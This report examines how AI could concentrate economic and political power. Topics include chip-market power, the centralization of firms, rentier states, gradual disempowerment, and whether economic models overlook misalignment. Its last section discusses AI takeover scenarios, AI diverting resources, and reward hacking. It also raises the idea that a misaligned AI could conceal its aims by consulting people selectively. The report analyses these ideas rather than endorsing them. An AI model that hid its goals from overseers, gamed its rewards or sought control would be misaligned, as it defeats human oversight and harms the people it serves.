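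Unusually high profits attract competitors. Google makes its own AI chips, and Amazon and Microsoft have been developing theirs. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of its financial filing.

Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Korinek and Vipra warn that a company with power over an essential input could use such purchases to favor its own products or shut out competitors. But a merger can also lower prices. If a chip costs 100 to make, and the chip maker and the cloud company each add 50%, the customer pays 225, whereas a merged company that added 50% once would charge 150.

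The developers are losing money partly because they are spending on future models as well as on serving today's customers, so their losses do not mean that selling AI can never be profitable. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was already 15%, while OpenAI, by the same kind of measure, spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Either company could look more profitable for a while by cutting back on research, but competitors and open models would soon catch up. For now, a Windfall Clause would raise nothing from either company.

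Users gain whatever AI is worth to them beyond its price. If a law firm pays $5 for AI work that would have cost it $50, it gains $45. If other law firms use the same AI, competition forces the firms to pass some of the saving on to their clients. No company reports these gains, so financial results understate how much goes to users. With prices falling toward running costs, users may already be receiving more than the developers. But someone who saves a few dollars on legal advice and loses their salary is still worse off.

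### Could AI move decisions to headquarters?

Even if AI developers earn little, AI could concentrate economic power by helping the companies that adopt it grow larger. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows which customers are loyal and which deliveries tend to be late, and much of this knowledge is hard to write down. Even if people could send it all to one place, no single mind could use it.

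In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens both obstacles. It can turn local know-how into data by learning from sales records, cameras and transcripts, and it can process far more data than any manager.

One of their examples is a café chain. A manager who owns her café has good reason to learn what the neighborhood likes, because that knowledge will still pay if she leaves the chain. If headquarters owns the café, she has less reason to make the effort, but headquarters can coordinate all the cafés. As long as her knowledge cannot leave her head, the model favors local ownership. Once it can, central ownership is sure to produce more if

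λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here N is the number of cafés and K is the number whose information headquarters can process. Coordination makes a manager's effort λ times as valuable, and α is the fraction of the uncoordinated value that she could achieve alone. With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, coordination has to make effort 12 times as valuable if headquarters can process information from only ten cafés. If AI lets it process information from all 100, 1.2 times is enough.

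Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in retail. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite and decided centrally what each would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across industries, companies that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow, mostly in sales rather than staff. This evidence fits the theory but mostly reflects older technology, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that it may not predict the effects of much more powerful AI.

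Knowledge can also flow the other way. Goldfarb's comment on the chapter, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that a franchise's headquarters also has plenty of knowledge about things like marketing and supply chains that is hard to transfer. With AI, an independent restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does. In one experiment Goldfarb cites, individuals with AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it. In the café formula, this would raise α, the share of the value that managers can achieve alone. If α were 90% instead of 20%, coordination would have to make effort about 1.9 times as valuable instead of 1.2 times.

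Brynjolfsson and Hitzig had already argued that the need for coordination still favors central control when local decisions depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb answers that online platforms such as Shopify coordinate many small sellers without owning them. But a platform with little competition can take much of the sellers' profit in fees, so the gains may not spread even if sellers are formally independent. Goldfarb's argument also depends on wide access to AI, which is more likely if several developers keep competing and open models stay close behind the leading ones.

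A deeper objection is that some knowledge does not exist until someone takes a risk in the market. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of the Sony Walkman. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record. People discovered they wanted one only after it launched in 1979, so more data about existing preferences would not have helped a planner.

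This is a strong argument against replacing the whole market with one AI planner, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mainly predict larger firms with less freedom for local managers. The Walkman fits that prediction quite well, since Sony's co-founder overruled the rest of the company. The example supports having several rival companies, each free to make its own bets, however centralized they are.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect some decisions to stay local, because the law requires a human, the situation is too rare for AI to have learned from, or a signal would take too long to arrive. They propose testing whether companies that adopt AI shift authority to headquarters. They also warn that larger companies can spend more on lobbying, and that those whose AI systems filter the news can influence what voters read.

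## Do citizens lose political power when their labor is no longer needed?

Rulers have usually needed work, taxes and military service from their people, who have used that need to win concessions. If AI supplied these things instead, citizens could lose influence even if no law changed and elections continued. Between 2021 and 2025, this worry about democracy grew into an argument that humanity could lose control of its affairs.

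### The valley between farming and automation

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, made an early version of the argument in a 2021 essay, *Is Democracy a Fad?* States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until democracy spread in the last 200 years. Trends of that length have reversed before. Some Greek city-states were close to democratic for a couple of centuries, and witch-hunting spread through early modern Europe and then vanished. Garfinkel estimated about a four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now, if people and states still exist. Other trends, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted much longer, and one reader suggested staying somewhat closer to even odds until someone had studied how often such trends survive.

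Garfinkel's explanation draws on a theory by Acemoglu and the economist James Robinson. Elites who let everyone vote risk having the majority tax or seize their wealth, while elites who refuse have to suppress revolts. They accept democracy when they would lose more by refusing. The table uses invented numbers to show how their choice could change twice.

| Economy | Cost to elites of accepting democracy | Cost of refusing it | Elites' choice |
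|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 60 | 20 | Refuse |
| Industrial | 30 | 50 | Accept |
| Automated | 60 | 10 | Refuse |

In a farming society, elite wealth is mostly land, which is easy to divide, so the poor have good reason to demand it. A car factory is much harder to divide, and its owners can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also benefit from tax-funded schools because they need educated workers. Crowded cities, long supply chains and mass armies make unrest more dangerous to the owners.

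Automation could undo all of this. Factory owners would no longer benefit from schooling, many people would depend on welfare and might vote for radical redistribution, and machines might suppress protests more effectively than police. Garfinkel describes the industrial age as a period favorable to democracy between two periods in which it can hardly develop. He also warns that such theories are hard to confirm, leave out culture and cannot explain many historical cases.

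### Inequality and political influence

Acemoglu (2021), in *Harms of AI*, applied similar reasoning to the technology of the day. He argued that workers can demand a say when their cooperation is essential, and that automation makes it less essential. He blamed developers for building tools that strengthen companies and governments against workers and citizens, and did not think this was inherent in AI. He doubted that more competition would be enough to change it. He acknowledged that no conclusive evidence showed the harms to be imminent or large.

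In *AI's Economic Peril* (2023), an article in the Journal of Democracy, Stephanie Bell and Anton Korinek describe a feedback loop between inequality and weakened democracy. Inequality gives the rich more influence and feeds corruption, populism and discontent. This weakens democracy, which is then less able to pass policies that limit inequality. In *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024), Bell and Korinek argue that a shock such as mass layoffs could speed up the loop until society settles into a state where income gaps are much larger and ordinary people have less say.

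Bell and Korinek recommend steering AI toward tools that help workers, strengthening unions, and ending tax rules that favor machines. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* cites Acemoglu's estimate that American taxes raise the cost of labor by about 25% but the cost of software and equipment by only 5%. Bell and Korinek also recommend direct protections for democracy, such as public campaign financing and limits on officials moving between government and industry. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) suggests that industry influence on government is already a concern, because AI needs so much capital that technology companies have a stronger interest in capturing their regulators.

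The first link in the loop, that inequality weakens democracy, is disputed. AFT's *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an article from an American teachers' union, argues that inequality helps elected leaders dismantle democracy by harassing the press and weakening the courts. But Kenworthy's *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy* finds that established democracies have hardly ever fallen in countries with a GDP per person above $10,000, and that public support for democracy in Europe and the United States has not declined. This is good evidence that rich democracies can withstand ordinary inequality, but weaker evidence about a fully automated economy, because all of these countries still needed their workers.

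### The intelligence curse

In The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. A rentier state gets its income from a resource such as oil, so it depends little on taxing its citizens. Drago and Laine argue that such a state has less reason to invest in its people, and that AGI would give every government and large company the same incentives.

Suppose a child's schooling costs the government $100,000 and raises the child's later earnings by $10,000 a year for 40 years. At a 30% tax rate, the government collects an extra $120,000, more than it spent. If AI lowers those extra earnings by 90%, the government collects only $12,000. Voters might still insist on schools, but the government would lose money on them.

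For the same reason, Drago and Laine doubt that a preference for human service would protect people. Even if most parents wanted a human teacher, few teachers would be hired if the parents had no income and nobody else had a reason to fund the school. Companies and governments could trade land, energy, chips and robots among themselves, and much of the economy might eventually run without ordinary consumers. A country that taxed AI heavily to support its people could fall behind one that did not.

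They expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. An oil state has reason to invest in its citizens because it needs some people to run its wells, ministries and army, and because it has to prepare for when the oil runs out. A state funded by AI might have neither reason.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies provided a similar share of revenue elsewhere, governments would depend much less on their citizens' work, though Norway shows that this alone does not necessarily end democracy.

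### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) take the argument furthest in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They make six claims:

1. Governments, markets and other large institutions now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them in line openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also implicitly, because the institutions depend on human work and thought.
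3. If institutions need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful behavior, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Institutions affect one another, so one that drifts can pull others along. A company can use its wealth to obtain favorable laws, for example, and the laws can make it richer.
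6. If the drift continues, people become unable to command resources or influence events, and might not even be able to keep themselves alive.

The section on the economy begins with competition between firms. AI may be cheaper and faster than people, and a firm that makes its AI wait for a manager's approval may lose business to one that doesn't. Firms may also stop training people because they expect AI to take over. Decisions about what to buy, build and invest in therefore pass to AI along with routine work, even if no one plans it.

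Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose total spending in the economy grows from 100 to 30,000, while human spending grows from 100 to 300. People are three times richer, but they now direct only 1% of spending, and businesses have little reason to design ports, power grids or products around their needs. This is relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer obtain what they need, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

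Economists had already described much of this, including the falling labor share and the incentives of rentier states. The fifth claim extends Bell and Korinek's loop to culture. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version published at a machine-learning conference, Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power shapes the stories people hear, which in turn shape political and economic behavior.

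In Garfinkel's account, as in Drago and Laine's, ordinary people lose power to an elite. Kulveit and colleagues' main addition is the idea that the elite could lose it too, because AI systems would make the important decisions while owners and politicians approved plans they no longer understood.

Two of their starting points are less secure than they may seem. The paper's only chart shows labor's share of income collapsing, but it follows just one of several scenarios from Korinek and Suh, as Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* In another, some tasks always remain too complex for machines, and labor keeps its share, at least at first. Nottingham adds that even then, high wages would give firms a reason to automate the remaining work. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* challenges the first claim, objecting that if institutions serve people less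 well than the paper assumes, society may already lack the ability to notice the drift and correct it.

### Taxes, strikes and soldiers

Automation would weaken different kinds of leverage at different times. By Dorrell's count, taxes on employment made up just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46% in Britain. A government that depends on these taxes has a strong interest in keeping people employed. The leverage this gives citizens would shrink gradually with labor's share of income, or faster if the government found other things to tax.

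Workers' leverage in a strike depends on how much output the strike stops. On the made-up island from the start of this report, 100 workers and 200 machines produce 600 tonnes of food, and the workers earn 400. If the machines are useless without people to run them, a general strike stops all production, so workers have more leverage than their share of income suggests. If the machines are perfect substitutes for workers, a strike stops only the 400 tonnes that the workers produce. With 10,000 such machines, the island produces 10,400 tonnes, and a strike reduces output by less than 4%.

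Strikes could therefore remain powerful until late in the process, as long as some essential tasks still needed people. But only the people doing those tasks would have this power. Dockworkers can close a country's ports, whereas unemployed office workers have no labor to withhold. In 2024 American dockworkers demanded a complete ban on automated cranes, gates and trucks. They did not get it, but they won protection against fully automated equipment. A year earlier, Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months and won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting. These strikes show that workers can still slow automation where employers need them.

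Soldiers and police officers have the last kind of leverage, because they can refuse orders. In 1917 much of the Petrograd garrison joined the crowds it was supposed to suppress, and the tsar abdicated within days. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers from 1900 to 2006. Largely nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%, partly because security forces are more likely to side with peaceful crowds.

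An army of autonomous drones would not change sides out of sympathy, as human soldiers might. A government could build one without AGI, so citizens could lose this leverage while most people still had jobs. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews theories of why democracies arose and lasted, and concludes that mass automation of labor and rising inequality are the greatest threats to them, with automated armies and cheaper repression as contributing factors. Automated armies might rank higher in a crisis, when a ruler who has lost an election needs someone to carry out illegal orders.

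Voting is a formal power that doesn't depend on having a job. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on giving AI agents a corporate form, proposes addressing the economic losses from gradual disempowerment through redistribution and the other losses through politics, since people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Garfinkel's argument is about whether elites would continue to respect those votes.

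### Does oil income weaken democracy?

Oil states offer the closest real-world test, because their governments can earn money with little help from most citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic five years later, even after adjusting for income, religion and previous regime. On a ten-point democracy scale, a country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait would score about 1.5 points lower because of its oil.

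Ross found tentative support for three explanations. Oil governments keep taxes low and spending high, so people demand less of them. These governments also spend more on internal security. And fewer people move into the industrial and service jobs where workers learn to organize. AI could have a version of each effect.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) challenged the claim that reliance on oil leads to dictatorship. Countries that rely on oil differ from others in many ways, and some of these differences may cause both the reliance and the dictatorship. Suppose two countries each earn $10 billion a year from oil. If bad government has kept the first country's economy at $20 billion while the second's has grown to $100 billion, oil makes up 50% of the first economy and only 10% of the second. Comparing the two would link reliance on oil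 to bad government even if oil had done no harm.

Haber and Menaldo therefore followed 168 countries over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They asked whether each country became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and in many of their tests higher resource income was associated with more democracy.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. Before the 1970s, foreign companies ran much of the world's oil production and kept a large part of the profits. Governments then nationalized the industry and collected the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross looked separately at the years after nationalization, oil did appear to make dictatorships less likely to become democracies. This reconciles most of the results, but the finding rests on only a few decades of data, in which many other things changed too.

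If they are right, it matters who receives the rent from AI. A government that owns or heavily taxes AI would resemble an oil state after nationalization. If private companies kept the income, the government might still need its citizens' taxes, but the companies could become powerful enough to compete with it. Most of the evidence also concerns dictatorships that failed to democratize. The Intelligence Curse cites a 2019 study in which Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

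*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) notes that mineral-rich economies tend to have low labor shares, wide gaps in wealth and poor records of democratic freedom. But its model also implies that a technology or policy that lowers labor's share can raise wages, so people could become richer and still lose political power.

### Can rulers be generous without sharing power?

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths per 1,000 young children fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Oman built public services quickly, while a small circle around Equatorial Guinea's president kept most of the money.

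Irwin and colleagues argue for taxing AI before governments lose interest in their citizens. They say most people live in abject poverty in some resource-rich states, including Oman and Saudi Arabia. The figures for Oman contradict this. Rentier states vary far too much for resource income alone to imply that their citizens are poor.

Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, arguing that rulers bought support with welfare only when they feared an uprising. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but are not reassured, since a ruler with AI surveillance and drones would have less to fear and could withdraw the welfare. Their conclusion is probably right about a ruler who acts only out of fear, but it applies less to one who also wants to be popular, or who can support everyone at trivial cost in a much richer economy.

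The citizens of Oman got hospitals and schools without the power to remove their sultan. So even if an automated economy kept people comfortable, they might still lose their political influence.

### Why did elites extend the vote?

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory implies that people who cannot threaten elites are unlikely to win power. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) tested the theory on Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832. In the Swing riots of 1830, farm laborers across southern England destroyed threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within ten kilometers of each of 244 English constituencies. In the 1831 election, the few people who could vote were more likely to choose reformers where there had been riots nearby.

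Resistance to automation once helped extend the vote, although the act left most men without it. The rioters had leverage because they could burn barns and the authorities had few means to stop them. The case supports the theory's claim that fear can produce reform. By the same logic, a government that could detect and prevent every riot would have less reason to grant reforms.

Elites have also had other motives for extending the vote. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argue that most of Britain's elite gained from a wider franchise because politicians who needed many votes had to offer public goods instead of favors for a few. Growing industrial cities badly needed such goods, including clean water and sewers. In an automated economy, elites would still share air, water and diseases with everyone else, so they would have some reason to want a government that provides public goods.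 A third explanation is that twentieth-century factories needed workers with middling skills. High demand for these workers raised their wages and made incomes more equal, so the rich had less to fear from their votes.

Acemoglu's recent writing is close to this last view. MIT Economics' *Retooling to help democracy revive* quotes him saying that the industrial age created "the tools for shared prosperity around which democracy organized". He argues that the loss of industrial jobs since 1980 has already alienated many American workers from democratic institutions.

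These theories mostly explain how people gained the vote, and they don't establish that people lose it once the original reason for granting it is gone. Habits, courts, constitutions and beliefs about equality may keep a democracy going long after elites stop needing workers.

### Norway and the pensioners

When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest bureaucracy, working courts and a critical press. Its public oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine treat Norway as proof that good institutions can break the curse, but think few countries could imitate them. Rich democracies have more reason for hope, since they would also face AI with established institutions. Norway's democracy has survived large oil rents, but about 70% of state revenue comes from other sources and the country still depends on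 its citizens' work, so its example doesn't show that a democracy can survive when labor has no value.

Retired people offer a partial test of whether citizens lose political power when they no longer work. In the 2020 American election, turnout was 76% among people aged 65 to 74 and 51% among those aged 18 to 24, according to the Census Bureau. Since 2011, Britain has raised its state pension by inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest, and politicians have been reluctant to end this policy even though it is costly.

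Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) shows that Social Security helped turn older Americans from the most disadvantaged age group into the most politically active one. The program gave them money, free time and a benefit to defend, so their political power is not simply left over from their working years. People who received a universal dividend from AI might similarly defend it if a government introduced it early enough.

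Pensioners have allies whom the unemployed might lack. Workers expect to grow old and want pensions when they do, whereas the owners of AI would not expect to become poor. The example therefore shows at most that people who don't work can keep political power in a society where most others still work.

### Would the elite lose power too?

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge. He agrees that citizens could lose their influence over the state. But he sees little reason why the heads of governments and AI companies would lose theirs if AI did what they wanted. They would have truthful advisers to warn them, and they would be few enough to agree on a solution. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely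 than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* answered that government AI would probably serve the institution rather than the person at its head. The British tax authority collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. Presidents and chief executives could become similar figureheads. An AI that obeyed the president personally would prevent this, but it would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and citizens and officials would resist.

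Critics of the comparison noted that British kings did not lose power slowly and unnoticed. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and Parliament's supporters drove out James II. The example shows that a title can survive the loss of the power behind it, but it also suggests that people who are losing power tend to notice and fight back.

Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "aligned". Davidson means AI that tells its users the truth and protects their interests. Kulveit's side means AI that does roughly what its developer wants, which could include flattering customers or helping a company beat its rivals at everyone's expense. Davidson assumes this weaker kind of alignment when he tries to build a stronger version of Kulveit's argument. In his scenario, about 20 developers compete, and customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. People gradually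 come to think it is fine for AI to spend resources on its own aims, and those who object lose ground because they use less AI.

Davidson also doubts that handing decisions to AI is always bad, since a well-aligned system might govern more wisely than people do. And he thinks society can wait to deal with a gradual problem until people understand it better. Waiting is reasonable for leaders, who would keep their power for most of the process, but ordinary citizens might understand the problem only after they had lost the means to address it. In an interview that Qureshi summarizes, a researcher warns that economic disempowerment could weaken resistance to other ways of concentrating power.

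### Resistance and the final catastrophe

Kulveit and colleagues' scenario involves surprisingly little social resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they describe feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it. New technology has long provoked organized resistance, from the Luddites who broke looms in 1811 to the recent screenwriters' strike. The workers whom AI displaces may be better at organizing than earlier ones, since many are skilled professionals. Countries would also respond differently. The European Union, with its stronger labor protections, might absorb the shock better than the United States.

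Jedlička expects politics to split into "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence to it. The conflict could begin before AI can replace most people, because people act on what they expect. Jedlička calls such a break in society a "social singularity" and thinks it could speed up, redirect or stop AI development.

This timing strengthens the objection, because people who resist early still have leverage through taxes, strikes and soldiers. But Jedlička offers historical parallels without estimating how likely resistance is to succeed, and the Luddites failed to stop the looms. He concedes that a crushed revolt could strengthen the existing order and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before any revolt. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolution but expect AI-assisted security forces to prevent it.

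Another complaint is that the scenario never explains how losing influence would lead to mass death. One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and more evidence like the paper's evidence on rentier states. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the step from a catastrophe to an existential outcome as a separate problem, and counts permanent disempowerment as one of several possible endpoints.

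Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of control over humanity's future as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives, so they need to show that the loss would be permanent, but not that people would die. In their account, people could die through absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot afford land, energy or food. This requires both very low incomes and a government that no longer helps.

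*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) proposes another route, in which many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption, weaken institutions until a modest shock sets off a chain of failures and civilization collapses. This scenario includes a final event but does not explain why the survivors could never recover.

In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that readers often accept that AI could make people economically irrelevant, then avoid considering the consequences for the state and culture. Some go back to debating details of the economic model, such as whether machines will ever give better massages. This may be true of some readers, but it doesn't answer critics who accept the economics and ask how those consequences would follow.

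The premises have very different amounts of support:

| Premise | What supports it | What is missing or contrary |
|---|---|---|
| Governments with large rents share less power | Comparisons of countries since the 1970s | No such pattern in data going back to 1800 |
| Elites concede power when they fear revolt | Britain in 1831 and welfare in Oman | Elites have had other motives too |
| Established democracies fail once they stop needing workers | Theory only | No democracy has yet been in this position |
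| Automation removes strikes and disobedient soldiers as a check | It follows if machines can do the work and the fighting | Workers still win strikes over automation |
| Power passes from all people to AI | Examples of rulers who became figureheads | Those rulers lost their power to other people |

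## Did treating AI as a factor of production hide misalignment from economists?

In most economic models, AI is a kind of capital, with an owner, a price and no aims of its own. Such models can represent AI taking people's jobs but not AI escaping its owners' control. Critics, including some economists, say this has kept the profession from seeing the danger of misalignment. They are right about most models of growth and wages, but less so about economics as a whole, which has long studied agents who do not do what they are asked.

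### What the equations leave out

In the simplest version of the task model that Aghion and colleagues use, total output is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where α is the share of tasks that machines do. The owners of the machines receive αY and the workers receive (1−α)Y, so if AI does 80% of the tasks and output is 1,000, owners get 800 and workers get 200. As with Davidson's feedback loop, the equation would be the same if the AI systems were secretly planning to keep the 800 for themselves.

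To allow for that, a modeler would need at least two more numbers: the fraction m of AI's income that AI systems divert to their own ends, and the yearly probability p that they seize everything else. Owners would then receive (1−m)αY, and the chance that people still controlled the economy after t years would be (1−p)^t. If p is 1%, that chance falls to 37% after a century. Both numbers are zero in the standard model and in Restrepo's, where computers do nearly all the work. Because human control is an assumption in these models, their results are not evidence that people will keep it.

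### Byrnes's charge

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes this accusation most forcefully in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, an August 2025 essay. By AGI he means AI that can found and run companies, do research and quickly learn to operate any robot. He argues that such AI would resemble workers more than tools, but economists' intuitions about "capital" come from tools such as injection-molding machines, which have no motives. People who have watched films about robots or know the history of colonialism, he says, immediately ask what motives such AI would have and who would win a fight.

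Byrnes thinks economics courses teach students to stop asking whether one side could gain more by killing the other and taking its property. Textbooks prove that trade is better for both sides than isolation, but say little about that option. Suppose an AI population could gain 30 by trading with people, or 100 by seizing what they own, minus the cost of the fight. If the two sides are evenly matched and fighting costs 90, seizure yields only 10, so trade is better for the AI. If the AI grows so strong that fighting costs only 10, seizure yields 90, three times as much as trade. Trade is still better than isolation in the second case, as the textbooks prove, but that doesn't make people safe.

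His other two complaints concern growth. Economists treat gross domestic product as a measure of how much the world changes, although a cheap invention can transform life and add little to GDP. They also expect markets to settle at a stable price. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, published in January 2025, Byrnes argues that the market for AGI would not settle. Labor keeps its value as the number of workers grows because people eventually find new things for them to do, while a product gets cheaper as manufacturers make more of it. AGI would be a worker that factories can mass-produce. When its price was high, investors would build more of it, and when its price was low, entrepreneurs would find more uses for it. Byrnes concludes that the economy would grow by far more than 100% a year. Economists reject this conclusion because no economy has ever grown that fast.

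### Can a wage model leave takeover out?

Economists can model wages on the assumption that alignment succeeds, just as they can study pensions without estimating the chance of nuclear war. Wages would hardly matter after an AI takeover, so such a model describes the futures in which wage policy is useful. Byrnes makes a similar assumption in his January essay, where he supposes that AGI does not take over so that he can discuss prices. But he calls the assumption highly dubious and says he expects a takeover.

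*Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* calls for that openness from economists. The essay argues that narrow models are acceptable as long as their assumptions are clearly marked, but that their results should not circulate as forecasts. If a conclusion needs ten independent assumptions and each is 60% likely to be right, the chance that all ten hold is only about 0.6%. Economists often assume without saying so that AI systems own nothing, buy nothing for themselves, and do not reshape what people want, and that property rights survive. The essay's examples are Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect on productivity and Trammell and Patel's work on inequality.

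One commenter on the essay asked for a model whose conclusion fails once these assumptions are dropped. Output could still grow explosively and labor's share could still shrink if some AI systems spent money on their own projects. This objection is strong for predictions but weak for policy. For example, giving every citizen shares in AI companies would not help them if AI systems stopped honoring the shares.

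Advice about how fast to roll out AI is just as sensitive to the assumption that alignment succeeds. Suppose a faster rollout would make everyone 20% better off if alignment succeeded, but would raise the chance of losing everything from 5% to 25%. If well-being is 1 after a successful slower rollout and 0 if everything is lost, expected well-being would fall from 0.95 to 0.90. A model that assumes alignment would include only the 20% gain.

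### Is the word "capital" to blame?

Calling AI "labor" is not enough to bring misalignment into an economic model. Barnett's model of falling wages counts AI systems as workers and still contains no takeover, because human workers in standard models do not seize factories either. These models leave out force. Economists include it when they study politics, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of democracy, where the poor can revolt. Byrnes's point about trade and violence is therefore stronger than his point about vocabulary.

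Byrnes's claim that training in economics causes the blind spot rests on conversations and on posts by a few prominent economists. Several economists who commented on the essay agreed with him, and one wrote that his colleagues understand the possible consequences of AGI less well than people chosen at random. Another commenter thought that economists leave out AI coups because they do not expect AI to become capable of them. Byrnes objects to people who cannot conceive of AGI, not to those who consider it and judge it unlikely. He admits that other fields have the same problem, and nobody has measured whether it is worse among economists.

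An economist who commented on *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* offered a more mundane explanation. Reviewers dislike unfamiliar setups and editors are cautious, so a small change to an established model is much easier to publish than a new kind of model. Economists may therefore leave misalignment out of their papers even if they worry about it.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

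Economists were writing about misalignment well before ChatGPT. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, compare the reward function that developers use to train an AI with an employment contract. No contract can say what to do in every situation, because people cannot foresee, describe or prove in court everything that might happen. Reward functions have the same gaps. OpenAI once rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing game, and the boat went round in circles hitting targets instead of finishing the race.

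A mover who is paid for each box carried across a room will walk around a vase that appears in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but the mover knows that breaking one could mean paying for it, getting fired or feeling ashamed. Law and custom supply what the contract leaves out. A robot with the same reward knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that developers cannot solve alignment just by writing better rewards, and that AI will need some way to consult human norms, as the mover does.

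They also draw on a result about jobs with several parts. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they spend less time teaching creative thinking, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. By the same reasoning, developers who want a self-driving car to be considerate may have to reward speed less than they could.

Their ideas are more speculative for AI powerful enough to resist changes to its goals. A misaligned AI loses more by being overruled than an aligned one, whose goals mostly match its overseers' goals. An AI's willingness to ask for human input might therefore reveal its aims. But a clever misaligned AI could hide them by asking only about decisions on which it already agreed with people.

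### Hanson's dissent

Hanson, whose 1998 growth model treated intelligent machines as workers, thinks economics gives reasons for calm. He has long argued that it matters more that future machines obey the law than that they share human values. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he responds to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who fears that AI will gradually learn to satisfy whatever people can measure while pursuing influence for itself.

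Hanson treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, to act on its behalf. An agent who knows things the principal doesn't can earn extra income, called an agency rent. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so as clever as possible, and still find modest rents. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch hiring ministers and doubts that the child would be worse off with more capable ones. He thinks anyone who expects AI to be different should have to show why.

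Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined this argument in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They found that principal-agent models nearly always assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. An AI catastrophe would probably involve an action nobody had thought of, so the models "assume, rather than show" that this danger is absent. They searched extensively and found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent, so the models generally treat Hanson's monarch as just as clever as the ministers.

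Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario requires enormous rents, and he said it does not. If AI agents produce 100 and keep 10 as rent, people receive 90. If AI then becomes a thousand times as productive and the proportions stay the same, people receive 90,000 and AI systems keep 10,000. People are far richer, but they now have a rival with over 100 times as much as people used to have. The losses come later, if the rival uses its wealth in a conflict, which a model of the employment relationship does not cover.

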